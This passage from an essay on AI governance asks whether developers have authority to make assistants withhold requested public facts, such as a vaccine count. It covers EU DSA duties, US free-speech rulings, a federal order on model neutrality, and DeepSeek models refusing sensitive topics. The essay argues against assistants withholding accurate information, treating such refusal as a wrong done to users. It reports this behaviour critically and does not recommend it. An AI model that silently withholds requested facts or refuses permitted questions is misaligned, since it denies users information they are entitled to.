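Defenders of developers can fairly reply that no assistant can include every relevant fact, so somebody has to decide what goes into each answer. If developers refused to decide, accidents in the training data would determine what was included. Lazar largely agrees. He thinks people gain too much from these systems to give them up, and that someone has to govern how people treat one another through them. In his earlier paper, he warns that if companies don't set responsible rules where the law doesn't, probably nobody else will soon.

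But having to make a decision gives a developer only as much authority as that decision requires. A passer-by who finds a lost child has to decide where to take her, but has no authority to choose her school. An assistant has to choose the order of its facts and the length of its reply, so the developer may set sensible defaults for both. This doesn't give the developer authority to withhold a number the user has requested, because the assistant can give the number and explain it.

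Lazar allows that unaccountable power may be acceptable in a rare emergency when nothing else would work. A developer that discovered a viral post telling people to drink a poison might block it before any public body could meet. The emergency would be a reason to filter for a few days while the developer sought proper review, but not indefinitely.

### What European law requires

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on August 31, 2026 that ChatGPT was a "very large online search engine". The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce risks, including those to public security, elections and fundamental rights. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* adds that OpenAI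 will need independent audits and could face fines of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Other assistants that search the web may receive the same designation if they have enough users.

It is less clear how far these duties apply to conversations that don't involve a web search. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts and searches the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't appear to separate these functions. They compare it with the designation of Snapchat, which covered its social network but not its messages. However, the DSA also requires companies to assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be one.

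If it is, the risk assessment could cover how ChatGPT selects and ranks information even when it doesn't search. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the new data access rules to help outsiders investigate this. Approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study serious risks and whether its safeguards work. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this right to study whether Google's AI Overviews reduce visits to news sites.

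The DSA gives individual users less help. It requires companies to explain in their terms and conditions how they restrict what users provide. Hosting services must also give reasons when they remove or demote a user's content, and online platforms must let that user complain. These rules suit someone whose Facebook post has disappeared. A lawyer might argue that refusing a prompt also restricts information the user provided, but the argument seems much weaker when an assistant answers the prompt and leaves out a public statistic. The user may therefore have no right to know why the vaccine count is missing, even after the extra duties apply.

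### Speech rulings in the United States

American law does more to protect companies from the state. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the laws were valid. But the majority said that choosing and ordering posts for a feed such as Facebook's is expressive activity, which the First Amendment protects, and that the government can't change a private speaker's selection just to get a better balance of views.

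The ruling didn't settle whether an assistant's answers are speech. Justice Barrett, who agreed with the result, suggested that the analysis might be different if a company left it to an AI system to judge posts. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered a chatbot's output directly, in a lawsuit a mother brought against Character Technologies after her son's suicide. The judge said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech, and her decision doesn't bind other courts.

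Even if courts eventually protect assistants' answers as fully as newspaper articles, that wouldn't give developers authority over their users. A right to free speech stops the government from interfering with what a developer says. The developer may still be treating users wrongly when it hides a figure from them, just as an article can be dishonest even if a newspaper has a legal right to print it.

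### Whether state direction would help

A government could answer part of the objection about authority by giving developers a legal mandate to filter. But Lazar points out that when governments delegated the enforcement of online copyright, platforms removed too much, because they avoid liability if they promptly remove pirated material. In effect, they rewrite copyright law without permission. A law that fined developers for "health misinformation" would give them a similar reason to withhold the vaccine count. The DSA's duty to reduce risks to health could have this effect too, unless regulators also penalise developers for withholding accurate information.

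In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma that models shouldn't favour. The order applies only to federal purchases, but a company might also change its public model to avoid maintaining two versions.

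The government is entitled to set standards for the tools its employees use, and a duty to acknowledge uncertainty is a good one. That duty would have barred an assistant from calling the claim that the COVID-19 virus was man-made "debunked" in February 2021. But officials might decide what counts as truth or ideology in ways that suit them. For example, officials who treat a laboratory origin as fact might penalise a model for accurately reporting that the intelligence agencies disagree about it.

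An elected government has a democratic mandate that a company lacks, but it may also have more to gain from hiding evidence about its own conduct. DeepSeek's models often refuse to discuss topics that are sensitive in China, which suggests what can happen when a state tells developers which values their models must express. A law can avoid much of this danger by regulating how developers decide without specifying which answers are right. It could require them to publish their rules, tell users when they have withheld a requested fact, and give independent reviewers access to the evidence. No official would then have to decide whether the vaccine count was too misleading to show, and Parliament or Congress could debate the law openly and repeal it later.
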